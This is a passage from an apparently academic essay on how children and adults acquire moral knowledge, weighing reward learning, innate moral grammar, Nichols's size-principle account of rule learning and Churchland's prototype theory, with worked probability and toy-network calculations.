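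Her example of guilt in dogs is less convincing. She describes a dog that hangs its head and skulks off when someone catches it doing something forbidden. A dog that was merely afraid of its owner would probably do the same. What the dog does when nobody catches it would be better evidence of whether it feels guilt.

In a study of ordinary children, Heikamp and colleagues found that those who were securely attached were better at holding back a response, and their analysis suggested an indirect link between attachment and internalisation. However, the mothers reported on both, and a mother who gets on well with her child may describe the child favourably on every question.

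### Asserting power and giving reasons

The psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways parents discipline children. In power assertion, parents use their authority or strength, for instance by threatening or smacking the child. In love withdrawal, they show their displeasure, for instance by refusing to speak to the child. In induction, they point out what the child has done to somebody else, as in "You pushed him, and now he's crying." According to *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood*, Hoffman thought induction worked best because it makes children feel guilty out of empathy with the victim, and this guilt helps them adopt their parents' values.

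A smack links pushing with a bad outcome. "Now he's crying" also links it with an effect on another person, and the child can use that link to judge other acts that nobody has punished yet. This would explain why induction might help children generalise better than power assertion does, and behave better when the parent is away. But induction is rarely pure explanation, because a parent who points out that the boy is crying usually sounds displeased.

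The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studied how willingly children comply. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a review of research on parents' methods, distinguishes willing compliance, in which children do as they are asked because they want to, from coerced compliance, in which they do so to avoid punishment or get a reward. Willing compliance could be a step towards internalisation, because the child has already adopted the parent's aim while the parent is present. But the review also notes that it can be hard to judge why a child complies. A girl who cheerfully puts away her toys may like tidying up, or may be hoping for dessert.

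Early studies seem to support Hoffman. *Themes and Theories Revisited* reports that children whose parents relied on commands and physical force were more aggressive and domineering, while children whose parents reasoned with them were more inclined to help others. One study also found that children whose mothers favoured forceful discipline were less popular with their peers.

These studies are largely correlational, so they don't show that reasoning with children causes them to internalise norms. Parents also react to how their children behave. It is easier to explain things calmly to a child who stops hitting when first told to. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* notes that children with conduct problems can provoke coercive behaviour in their parents, some of whom are already stressed and have few resources to cope. Parents and children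 also share genes, which may make both gentle or both irritable.

If forceful discipline does make children more aggressive, the cause may be the parent's example rather than the lack of explanation. A parent who smacks a child for hitting also demonstrates hitting. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to compare parents who are equally gentle but differ in how much they explain.

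Making children feel guilty may also have drawbacks. *How parents leverage guilt and pride* describes research in which guilt induction by parents was associated with worse relationships between parents and adolescents, in both European-American and Hong Kong Chinese families. Guilt induction is not quite what Hoffman recommended, since a parent can do it without mentioning any victim except herself. But the two can be close, as when a parent says "Look how sad you've made me."

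### When the teacher allows hitting

Young children seem to connect some norms with the harm that breaking them causes. Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and other psychologists told children simple stories about someone who breaks a norm, and asked whether the act would still be wrong if a teacher or parent allowed it. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if adults permit it and there is no rule against it, and they give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

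Children distinguish moral from conventional rules in their behavior as well as in interviews. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but not when it tries to opt out of a conventional one. As the title indicates, children and adults also react physically in different ways to the two kinds of breach. Older children also make this distinction. In *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*, Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children, 32 early adolescents and 31 adolescents about breaches that an authority had allowed. All three age groups were less willing to accept moral breaches than other breaches.

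Simple reward learning can explain part of this. The boy with a value of −0.875 for hitting would still feel an aversion to it if a teacher said it was allowed, because the teacher's permission doesn't change the stored value. But if his parents had scolded him just as often for using first names, he should still feel an equal aversion to that when a teacher allows it. To explain why children treat the two differently, a reward learner would need to treat permission as part of the context and to have learned that it makes using first names safe but not hitting. Few children have enough experience of officially permitted hitting to learn this. It is simpler to suppose that they expect a blow to hurt the victim no matter who allows it. The reasons children give support this, although people can also invent reasons for an aversion they already have. Cushman gives the example of adults who condemn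 harmless incest and then search for harm it might do.

Adults may help children tell moral breaches from conventional ones by responding to them differently. Smetana observed toddlers with their carers and found that adults tended to answer moral breaches by pointing to the harm done, and conventional ones by referring to rules or disorder. If so, children hear reasons that fit the distinction from early on. They also see and feel the harm for themselves. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, note that infants hit and help more and more often during their first year, and that their families respond with strong signals of disapproval and encouragement.

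Dahl and Srinivasan contrast two kinds of theory. In the first, parents lead children to adopt the values of their culture. In the second, called constructivist, children work out moral views as they try to make sense of their dealings with others. Constructivists can more easily explain why a three-year-old would disagree with a teacher, or why a generation would reject its parents' values. On the constructivist view, "internalisation" is slightly misleading, because a child doesn't simply take in a finished norm.

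The distinction is less clear in disputed cases. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that people sort issues differently. Some regard abortion as a private decision and others as a moral wrong, often because of their beliefs about God. This doesn't undermine the finding about hitting, where the harm is obvious, but it suggests that what counts as a moral matter depends partly on beliefs children learn from others.

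### Adults still learn from outcomes

The outcomes of following moral rules can change how much adults rely on them. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other broke it for apparently better results. After each choice, participants read what happened next. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. In one group, cost–benefit reasoning always led to good outcomes and following the rule always led to bad ones. In the other group, the outcomes were reversed.

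In the first experiment, when the cost–benefit option led to good outcomes, the share of people choosing it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. When following rules led to good outcomes, that share fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Participants' choices changed more consistently than their judgements of how right the acts were.

The participants could have drawn different lessons from the same outcome. Someone who tells a painful truth and sees it end well may conclude that it is good to speak up, or that it is good to follow moral rules. The researchers could separate these lessons because the rule sometimes required people to act and sometimes to refrain. In the second experiment, 89.4% of participants in the group where cost–benefit reasoning succeeded seemed to learn about ways of deciding. In the other group, 27.9% seemed to learn this, and 67.3% seemed to learn whether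 to act or refrain. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost–benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas different dilemmas involved different rules, so learning that it is good to tell the truth does not teach someone about killing.

The second experiment also tested whether these outcomes had changed people's predictions or their aversions. Participants changed their estimates of how likely each kind of decision was to turn out well. But their feelings about harmless versions of typically harmful acts, such as shooting a prop gun, differed little between groups. A dozen or so stories may be enough to change what people expect without changing what they find repugnant.

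Some of the learning carried over to decisions about real money. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one supporting conventional medical research. Those for whom cost–benefit reasoning had worked gave the first charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 in the other group. The difference was barely significant, and the larger third experiment found no clear effect on donations across all participants. The effect was stronger among people who had learned about ways of deciding, and in the fourth experiment these people still showed it about two hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study. It is not known whether the effect lasts longer. Outside the laboratory, neither rules nor cost–benefit reasoning succeeds every time, and people often never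 find out the results of their decisions.

Feedback can even teach adults a moral rule that has no reason behind it. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, asked 130 adults to imagine that kidnappers held two groups of hostages and that they could save only one. Pictures of dice represented the groups, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both groups always had the same number of people. Over 30 trials, some participants saw the word "correct" when they saved the group with more spots, and others when they saved the group with fewer. A third set got no feedback. The participants who got feedback learned whichever rule it favoured and kept following it in 20 more trials without feedback.

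The final trials of a second experiment included options that would save more people, and participants preferred these when they conflicted with the learned rule. They may never have thought the number of spots mattered morally, and may simply have been giving the answer the experimenters seemed to want. That would be obedience, which a word like "correct" can produce without the learner internalising the rule.

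## Whether children end up with rules after all

Children could learn morality mainly from examples and feedback, as step 1 of the argument claims, and still end up with the rules that step 3 calls unnecessary. For example, a father who scolds his daughter for tearing a library book probably says nothing about the time she watched her brother tear one and didn't stop him. She is still likely to grow up thinking, as most people do, that doing harm is worse than allowing it, although hardly anyone teaches children this distinction. If she worked it out from a handful of scoldings, she may have formed a rule that nobody stated to her.

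### Distinctions that people draw but cannot explain

To find out which distinctions people draw, psychologists compare their verdicts on pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2011), in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, describe an experiment of this kind with about 300 people, most of them from English-speaking Western countries. It tested three principles, each of which ranks one way of bringing about a harm as worse than another way of bringing about an equal harm. People's verdicts fitted the principles in 17 of the 18 pairs. The researchers also asked for justifications, and counted how many people mentioned the difference that seemed to have guided them:

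| Worse | Less bad | People who mentioned the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused by acting | Harm caused by failing to act | 80% |
| Harm involving physical contact with the victim | Harm without contact | 60% |
| Harm intended as a means to a goal | Harm foreseen as a side effect | 30% |

The trolley cases illustrate the distinction that people found hardest to explain. Someone who pushes a man in front of the trolley uses the man's body to stop it, while someone who diverts the trolley foresees a worker's death that does nothing to save the other five.

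Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, had found a similar gap in three experiments with 125 adults. They largely agreed about which acts were permissible, but they gave widely different reasons and consistently failed to state the principles that seemed to guide their judgements. The adults often seemed puzzled that a small change in the wording of a story could change their minds.

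In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) distinguish *expressed* knowledge, which people can put into words, from *operative* knowledge, which guides them. A baseball player who runs to the right spot to catch a ball has operative knowledge of its path, even if he couldn't describe it. Asking people for their moral rules is therefore a poor way to find out whether their operative moral knowledge consists of rules.

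### The argument for an innate moral grammar

John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser explain this gap by comparing morality with language, as the political philosopher John Rawls had suggested. They follow the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that speakers judge sentences by unconscious rules and that children are born with some of the principles behind them. The corresponding argument about morality goes like this:

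- People can judge an unlimited number of new cases, and their judgements follow fine distinctions, such as the one between intended and foreseen harm.
- A stock of memorised verdicts could not produce such judgements, so the mind must contain a system of rules and concepts that does.
- Children get too little evidence to learn this system, because adults rarely state its rules and often couldn't if they tried.
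- So children must have part of the system from birth.

In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) calls the inference that people have moral rules the argument for moral grammar, and the inference that moral knowledge is at least partly innate the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus. Chomsky uses *poverty of the stimulus* to mean that the evidence a child receives is too thin to explain what the child comes to know. *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010) proposes that people's apparently unbounded capacity for moral judgement depends on a small set of implicit rules.

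Mikhail also proposes particular rules. He thinks people judge trolley cases like intuitive lawyers, using a prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect, which roughly allows some harms as side effects of a good aim but not as means to it. To apply such rules, a person has to break an act into parts, which Mikhail and colleagues represent as an "act tree". When someone diverts the trolley, the main line of the tree runs from throwing the switch to saving the five, and the worker's death is on a side branch. When someone pushes the man, hitting him with the trolley is on the main line. Because the rules apply to the trees, they can distinguish the two cases even though the number of deaths is the same.

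The four-case network from the beginning shows a weakness in inferring rules from behaviour. An observer's rule fitted all the network's outputs, although the network stored no such rule. The philosopher Ron Mallon makes a similar objection to Hauser and colleagues, who are looking for principles in people's minds. They acknowledge that so far they know only that their three principles describe people's verdicts. The principles might even apply earlier, when people interpret what somebody did and intended, rather than in a faculty for moral judgement.

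The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgements consist of emotions. Hauser and colleagues reply that something must still determine which acts arouse the emotion, and that the moral faculty does this. They also describe six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes that links emotion to decision-making. These patients were more willing than other people to approve of throwing a man off a bridge to save five, though many of their other moral judgements were normal. So emotion seems to affect some moral judgements. But it need not be a rule that makes an act arouse emotion, since pushing could arouse it in someone who was punished for pushing as a child.

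Defenders of moral grammar again point to language to support the claim that children get too little evidence. English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but nobody shortens "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser and colleagues observe that young children never make this mistake, although no one has taught them the rule or listed the exceptions. They conclude that children start with a principle that rules it out.

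The argument about morality needs an equally good example. Mikhail and colleagues reason that people cannot explicitly teach a principle they are unaware of, so the principle must be innate. The conclusion is unjustified, because children learn many things without explicit teaching, including the right way to push a snail shell. A better argument would show that no general ability to learn could extract the principle from what children see and hear. In their reply to Prinz and Mallon, Hauser and colleagues suggest a different kind of evidence, a comparison of how people learn a first and a second moral system. People learn their first language quickly and without lessons, but a second one slowly and with effort. Hauser and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically made the same comparison for morality.

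Some evidence supports the claim that children get little explicit moral teaching. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which parents rarely gave explicit moral instruction, and when they did, it was mostly phrases like "No!" or "Don't!" But how much a child can learn from a "Don't!" depends on how she reasons about it.

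### How four scoldings can favour a narrow rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols agrees that people end up with rules, but he thinks they learn the fine distinctions from ordinary evidence. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose that children use the *size principle*, which researchers also use to help explain how children learn words. If two hypotheses fit the evidence, the one that allows fewer possibilities gains more support, and the difference grows with each further example that fits both.

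May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who has dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up lower than six. A ten-sided die could produce these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence. Any particular series of 12 such rolls is about 459 times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

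The same reasoning applies to the girl and the library book. Suppose she is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids five kinds of event, all of them things she might do to a book: tearing it, scribbling in it, chewing it, getting it wet or throwing it. The wide rule forbids these and also letting her brother do any of them, which makes ten. If each scolding is a random pick from everything the rule forbids, then

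probability of the examples = (1 / size of the rule)ⁿ

where the size is the number of kinds of event the rule forbids, and n is the number of scoldings. Her father scolds her four times, each time for something she did:

- Under the narrow rule, the probability of these four scoldings is (1/5)⁴ = 1/625.
- Under the wide rule, it is (1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000.

The scoldings favour the narrow rule by 10,000 to 625, or 16 to 1, because the wide rule is twice as big and so the ratio doubles with each of the four examples. If the girl thought the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 94% sure of the narrow one. She has learned that she may not damage books but need not stop others from doing so, although nobody told her this or gave her an example of what is allowed. One scolding for letting her brother tear a book would rule out the narrow rule.

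May explains how Nichols extends the account to other distinctions, such as the one between harms people intend and harms they only foresee. A boy might make a classmate cry on purpose, to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that it will make her cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against only those. Similarly, a child who hears only that it is wrong to steal from members of her own community should infer that the rule protects only them.

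### If the examples are not a fair sample

The figure of 16 to 1 depends on treating the father's scoldings as a random sample of the rule's violations. Suppose instead that he believes in the wide rule but only comments on what his daughter does, because he notices a torn book in her hands but not her failure to protect one. Then all his scoldings come from the five kinds of doing, whichever rule he holds. Each kind has probability 1/5 under both rules, so the four scoldings favour neither.

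If he also comments on failures to prevent damage, but in only one scolding out of five, each kind of doing has a probability of 4/5 × 1/5 = 4/25 under the wide rule, compared with 1/5 under the narrow rule. One scolding then favours the narrow rule by 1.25 to 1, and four favour it by only about 2.4 to 1.

This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary moral learning is rational, because parents probably notice what children do more readily than what children allow to happen. A girl who understood her father's habits could correct for them. If she didn't, she would become confident of the narrow rule for a bad reason. The size principle could still explain why people distinguish doing from allowing, but the explanation would no longer show that the evidence justified the distinction.

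The calculation also starts with only two candidate rules. If the girl considered every logically possible rule, the smallest one to fit the evidence would forbid only what her father had scolded her for, and she would not generalise. Partington and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which other researchers had noticed in word learning. Something must make some rules more plausible than others before she sees any evidence, and a defender of moral grammar could say that it is innate.

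Children surely inherit part of what they use to make moral judgments. Heyes (2023) writes in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that Nichols and his colleagues assume children inherit rich resources for thinking, including the concepts of agent, intention and cause. Hauser and colleagues say that people's ideas of actions, intentions and consequences are not specific to morality. Researchers still dispute whether children also inherit anything specifically moral, such as principles for turning those ideas into a moral judgment.

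### Expecting new rules to resemble old ones

Experiments suggest that people need far fewer than four examples. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) describe earlier experiments by Nichols and colleagues in which one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer an *act-based* rule, which forbids producing the outcome but not merely allowing it. In the library-book case, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People therefore seem to expect act-based rules before they see any evidence about the rule in question.

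This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it by forming an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what kind of hypothesis to expect. Most of the rules a child learns are act-based, so she comes to expect that the next one will be too. If her experience makes her think that act-based rules are nine times as common as wide ones, one scolding raises the odds that a new rule is act-based to 18 to 1, slightly more than four scoldings did without that experience.

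Ayars and Nichols tested whether the rules people have already learned change what they expect a new rule to cover. In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three *consequence-based* rules, which also forbade allowing an outcome. They then saw evidence about a new rule, and those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that it also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had read about laws that applied even to accidents were more likely than those who had read about act-based laws to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

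So people can form overhypotheses about rules, and a few examples are enough to shift them. This doesn't show that people's usual preference for act-based rules arose in the same way. The preference could be innate but weakened by experience, and Ayars and Nichols claim only that it might be learned. The sampling problem also applies here. If a girl learned all her earlier rules from adults who mostly overlooked what she allowed to happen, she may have mistaken some wide rules for narrow ones, and she would then base her expectation about the next rule on these mistakes.

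*Rational Rules* (Nichols, 2021) proposes how people learn two further features of moral thinking. People tend to assume that anything not forbidden is permitted. May describes how they might learn this from the way adults teach. If a mother lists three things her son mustn't touch at his grandmother's house, she has presumably mentioned everything that matters, so he can infer that the rest is fine. By the same reasoning, a list of things he *may* touch ought to suggest that the rest is forbidden.

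People also treat some norms as universal and others as binding only on certain groups. Nichols thinks they use disagreement as evidence of which kind a norm is. An Australian child may believe that July is a winter month everywhere until she sees films in which people call it a summer month. She can then suppose that both sides are right about their own part of the world. Similarly, a child who finds that people disagree about marrying cousins but agree about stealing could conclude that only the norm about cousins varies from group to group. This might partly explain why three-year-olds distinguish hitting from using a teacher's first name, although they also give the victim's pain as a reason.

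### Testing the size principle on children

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle directly, with 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight. They asked *who* a rule covered, not whether it covered allowing something as well as doing it. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers from the same group and labelled each one "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether the rule also applied to a ribbon-wearer from the other group.

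The researchers varied the size of the group from which the four came. When it made up half the island, a rule for that group alone was half the size of a rule for everybody, so the odds are the same 16 to 1 as in the library-book case. The table compares the size principle's predictions, for a learner who started out neutral, with how often people extended the rule to the other group:

| Share of the island in the rule-breakers' group | Odds in favour of a rule for that group only | Predicted chance that the rule covers the other group | Adults | Children |
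|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | about 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' judgements shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but by much less. Among the children, only the seven- and eight-year-olds' judgements shifted with group size. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, though their answers depended somewhat on group size when the researchers asked them what the rule was.

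Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out inclined to think that rules apply to everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the four rule-breakers were a random sample, which should have made them change their judgments less than the formula predicts. But doubt alone should have left a neutral learner undecided, and the youngest children extended the rule 66% of the time even when it was most likely to be narrow. The experiment therefore supports the size principle as a partial account of how adults and older children interpret rules, but offers less support for using it to explain what three-year-olds know. Participants also heard at the start that the island had rules, so the experiment can't show that people form rules from scolding alone.

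### What statistics may leave out

May thinks Nichols's account covers only part of moral learning. Nichols argues that children learn "Respect your elders" because adults tell them to, not through good and bad experiences, as a rat learns to avoid an electrified corner of its cage. May agrees, but points out that adults seldom describe the exceptions. Children hear that they mustn't lie, and might learn from experience that nobody punishes white lies and that white lies from others don't hurt much. On this view, children get a rule from teaching, and reward learning helps them fill in its details.

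He also notes that many rules cover what people fail to do or foresee without intending. People wrong others by not paying debts, answering emails, washing dishes or remembering birthdays. Nichols can reply that people learn these wider rules from wider evidence, and one scolding for a forgotten birthday would indeed be strong evidence. But a theory that explains why people prefer narrow rules still has to explain why they accept these wider ones so readily.

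May's most interesting objection concerns adults who change their minds. In Nichols's account, people learn mainly from what their parents or society count as a violation, so the account can't easily explain how they come to disagree with their society. Many Americans of different ages and religions became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, and May doubts that some authority told them to. He suggests that people learned that a child or friend they loved was gay and could no longer consistently condemn other gay people. Someone who reasons this way may end up with a broader rule, but she could compare the two cases without having a rule for either.

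### What makes a mental representation a rule

Moral grammar and Nichols's account differ on where rules come from, but both imply that people have them. If either is right about the mechanism, step 3 is false for human beings, even if no adult ever states the relevant rules to a child. Nichols's account leaves step 1 largely intact, because children still learn much of their morality from labelled examples. Moral grammar also weakens step 1, because examples would then only help develop something children already have.

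However, neither theory explains much about the mechanism. Mikhail concentrates more on what the mind computes than on how the brain does it, and Partington and colleagues describe their model as an account at the same level. The model's candidate rules are "structured, symbolic representations", but this describes the researchers' mathematics. A girl who grows more confident of the narrow rule after each scolding may have two candidate rules in her head, or graded connections that produce the same pattern of confidence. It is a separate question whether those connections would themselves amount to rules. The size principle is therefore compatible with step 3 if a system without symbolic rules can learn in the same way.

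The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich do propose a mechanism, which Heyes considers the only attempt so far to specify how the mind processes norms. It has two main parts, both innate and specialised for norms. The first detects signs of a norm in the child's surroundings, works out its content and passes this to the second. The second stores the result in a "data base of normative rules", motivates the child to follow the rules for their own sake, detects violations and motivates her to punish them. If such a database exists, step 3 is wrong about people.

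Heyes argues that the evidence doesn't require anything so specialised. All human societies have norms, but this could be because they found similar solutions to similar problems. Reading and writing are important too, yet they are too recent for people to have evolved an innate mechanism for them. She also reports that people mix up what is common with what is right. When children between four and 13 were told that members of a group usually listen to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and said things like "that's not allowed". A mechanism that stored only norms about what people ought to do should be less affected by what they usually do.

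Heyes's deeper objection is that nobody has said what the database contains. The clearest examples of rules are spoken or written sentences, such as "Drive on the right". If the database holds such sentences, Sripada and Stich have assumed an answer to what research on norms is supposed to find out, which is what goes on in people's minds when they follow a norm. If it holds something else, it is unclear what makes it a rule rather than another kind of mental representation, such as an expectation or an aversion. Other researchers write of "standards" instead, but Heyes thinks this leaves open whether someone has to represent a standard or just behave in line with it.

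Heyes starts from how people behave when they comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. She attributes this behaviour partly to implicit processes that humans share with other animals and use for many purposes, and partly to explicit reasoning that children develop through social interaction. On her account, step 3 can be true of a child who shares her food without thinking about it. Step 3 fits her account less well when the child argues about what the norm requires, because the child is then reasoning about something that people can state.

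How a learner responds to a change may indicate whether it has a rule. Suppose the girl's father tells her that from now on she must also stop her brother from damaging books. If she stores a rule with separate parts for who must do what, she can change one part and at once judge all ten kinds of event correctly. The four-case unit can't take in this announcement and would have to learn from new corrections. A child old enough to understand her father could probably adjust at once, which suggests that by then she has something like a rule, but not that she already had one when she first objected to a torn book.

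## Moral knowledge as comparison with typical cases

On Paul Churchland's account, the girl has learned what typical cases of damage are like rather than a rule about library books, and she judges a new event by how closely it resembles those cases. He calls each typical case a prototype, by which he means a location in a space of possible brain activity, not a picture or a remembered occasion.

### Activity as a point in a space

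Churchland compares a group of neurons to a television screen. The screen shows a face by setting each pixel to a certain brightness. Similarly, each neuron is active to some degree, and the pattern of activity across the whole group represents something. If the group has only two neurons, with activity between 0 and 1, a pattern is a pair of numbers such as (0.7, 0.4), or a point on a graph. With three neurons, the point is in a three-dimensional space, and with 80 neurons, the space has 80 dimensions. Distances work the same way in 80 dimensions, even though nobody can picture them. The space of all possible patterns is the group's activation space.

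In Churchland's face network, 4,096 input units hold the image of a face and feed 80 middle units, which represent the face as a point in an 80-dimensional space. The middle units connect to five output units, each for a different emotion, such as happiness or anger.

Before training, the points for happy and angry faces are mixed together. Every face passes through the same connections, so each small correction to them moves the points for many faces at once. After enough corrections, happy faces land in one region and angry faces in another. Most of the information in the image is lost before it reaches the output cells, which only have to tell the two regions apart.

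Churchland calls this network a "cartoon" and reports no results from training it. But he has also described a network that researchers trained to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Its activation space was divided into regions for faces and non-faces. The face region was divided into male and female regions, which contained a small area for each person the network had learned to recognise.

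Churchland suggests that the brain arranges actions in a similar way. The largest division separates morally significant acts from the rest, and the significant acts are then divided into bad and praiseworthy ones. The region for bad acts contains smaller regions for lying, cheating, stealing, tormenting and so on, with similar vices close together. On his account, a person sees an act as cruel when their pattern of brain activity falls in the region for cruelty, and the prototype is the centre of that region. He labels his drawing of this moral space "conjectural", since it isn't based on brain measurements.

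Churchland also estimates how many prototypes a brain could hold. The cartoon network uses 327,680 connections for five emotions. At the same rate, a brain with 100 trillion connections could hold about 1.5 billion prototypes, which he regards as a theoretical upper limit. The rate is a guess, because there is no evidence that a category like theft takes as many connections as a category like boredom.

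### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a network's middle layer has only two units, and training has placed typical acts of cruelty around the point (0.9, 0.2) and typical friendly teasing around (0.3, 0.8). A boy now makes fun of his friend's haircut, which produces the pattern (0.7, 0.4). To find the distance to each prototype, we square the difference for each unit, add the squares and take the square root:

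- Distance to cruelty: √((0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.2)²) ≈ 0.28
- Distance to teasing: √((0.7 − 0.3)² + (0.4 − 0.8)²) ≈ 0.57

The remark is closer to cruelty, so the network classifies it as cruel. With 80 units, the sum would have 80 terms instead of two.

The network doesn't have to store the prototypes anywhere or calculate any distances. Two output units like the one in the four-case example can make the same comparison if training gives them the right weights and biases:

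- Total for cruelty = (0.9 × first unit) + (0.2 × second unit) − 0.425
- Total for teasing = (0.3 × first unit) + (0.8 × second unit) − 0.365

Each prototype's coordinates are its weights, and its bias is minus half the sum of their squares, so the nearer prototype always gets the larger total. For the remark about the haircut, the totals are 0.285 for cruelty and 0.165 for teasing.

An observer can describe these two units as comparing cases with prototypes, although they only add weighted numbers. The observer's rule in the four-case example was the same kind of description. "Prototype", like "rule", can therefore refer either to something in the mechanism or to a convenient summary of what the mechanism does.

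The prototype theory makes some predictions that a simple rule doesn't. If people judge by resemblance, typical cases should be easier to recognise than odd ones, and some cases should fall near a border between categories. Churchland also expects moral perception to depend on context. Connections from later layers back to earlier ones bring in background knowledge and current interests, so the same event can produce different patterns on different occasions. He adds that people tend to jump to conclusions by assigning an unclear case to the nearest prototype.

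### Disagreement as rival prototypes

Churchland gives an example from a school lunch. A pupil notices Johnny quietly taking a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. Within a second she sees this as theft and tells him off in front of the class. The prototype of theft leads her to expect that the banana belongs to Michael, that he will be upset, and that there will be a noisy quarrel if nobody steps in. If she then learns that Michael had stolen the banana earlier and Johnny was taking it back, her brain activity moves to a different region and she suddenly sees the event differently.

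Similarly, in the haircut example, suppose someone explains that the two boys trade insults every morning and both enjoy it. If this moves the pattern from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.6), the two distances swap, and the remark now counts as teasing.

Johnny's movements look the same whether he is stealing the banana or taking back his own, and the difference is who owned it beforehand. Resemblance can separate the two cases only if the pattern of activity already includes ownership, and the theory doesn't explain how ownership becomes part of the pattern. The four-case unit avoided the same problem because its designer supplied inputs for harm and consent.

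One person can also be torn between two prototypes. Churchland imagines somebody who hears a trivial but hurtful remark about a friend. Keeping quiet would protect the friend's feelings, but passing it on would be honest. The situation resembles both a typical kindness and a typical concealment, so the person may switch back and forth between the two views. Two people with identical moral training can also disagree about such a case because they notice different things or know different facts. Disagreement is harder to resolve when their upbringing has given them different prototypes.

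On this account, people argue by trying to move each other's patterns of activity from one region to another. Churchland's main example is the dispute over abortion. Opponents of abortion cite any innocent human person's right to live, and defenders cite a woman's right to control her own reproduction. He thinks citing these rules seldom settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether an early fetus is a person. Defenders compare it to a cluster of cells, or to a newly planted acorn that is not yet an oak. Opponents compare it to a defenceless person, and ask why it would be wrong to kill a newborn baby but not a fetus.

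People often argue by comparison, and the theory describes this well. But agreeing on the category doesn't settle what anyone may do. Someone who sees a fetus as a person will conclude that abortion is wrong only if she also thinks killing persons is wrong. Churchland can reply that the prototype of a person includes how persons should be treated, but this link between category and treatment then functions as a rule.

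People can also accept that a fetus is a person and still believe that a woman may refuse to carry it. They might compare her with someone who refuses to donate a kidney. Churchland would expect them to reason by comparison, but this comparison concerns how to weigh two rights against each other rather than what a fetus is.

Churchland's theory can also account for general moral principles. Thomas Hobbes, for example, presented people's various duties as parts of a social contract. Churchland describes such a discovery as a change in activation space, in which situations that used to activate many separate prototypes come to activate a single broader one. This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute, because someone could redescribe any principle a person applies as a very broad prototype.

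### Animals without language

Even if people have moral prototypes, they may have rules as well. Churchland offers three arguments that rules cannot be what guides moral behaviour. The first is that literal rules require language, which only humans have, yet many other animals live in orderly groups. Besides the chimpanzees that return stolen food, he mentions wolves that comfort a wounded companion and lions that share a kill among those that joined the hunt.

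Churchland adds the case of a relative the family called Aunt Betty. A stroke had destroyed the areas of her brain responsible for language, so she could no longer understand or form a sentence. She could still drive, shop and cook dinner. When the family visited, she comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

Neither the lions nor Aunt Betty can have been consulting a sentence such as "share fairly". But a rule might exist in the brain in some other form, which is all that defenders of moral grammar claim, and it could survive the loss of speech. Aunt Betty had also learned right from wrong while she could still talk, so her case suggests that people can use moral knowledge without language, but not that they can acquire all of it that way. Her story is also a family memory rather than a test, and her visitors probably did not ask her to solve unfamiliar moral problems.

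### Skills that nobody can put into words

The second argument compares morality with skills. An experienced basketball player can tell a novice to dribble towards the other team's basket and pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. Churchland says this advice would hardly help the novice, because it leaves out how to spot the free teammate and fool a defender. Pianists and chess masters also learn through years of practice and cannot put most of their knowledge into words. Churchland regards moral knowledge as a skill too, so he doubts that anyone can acquire a moral character through a sudden conversion.

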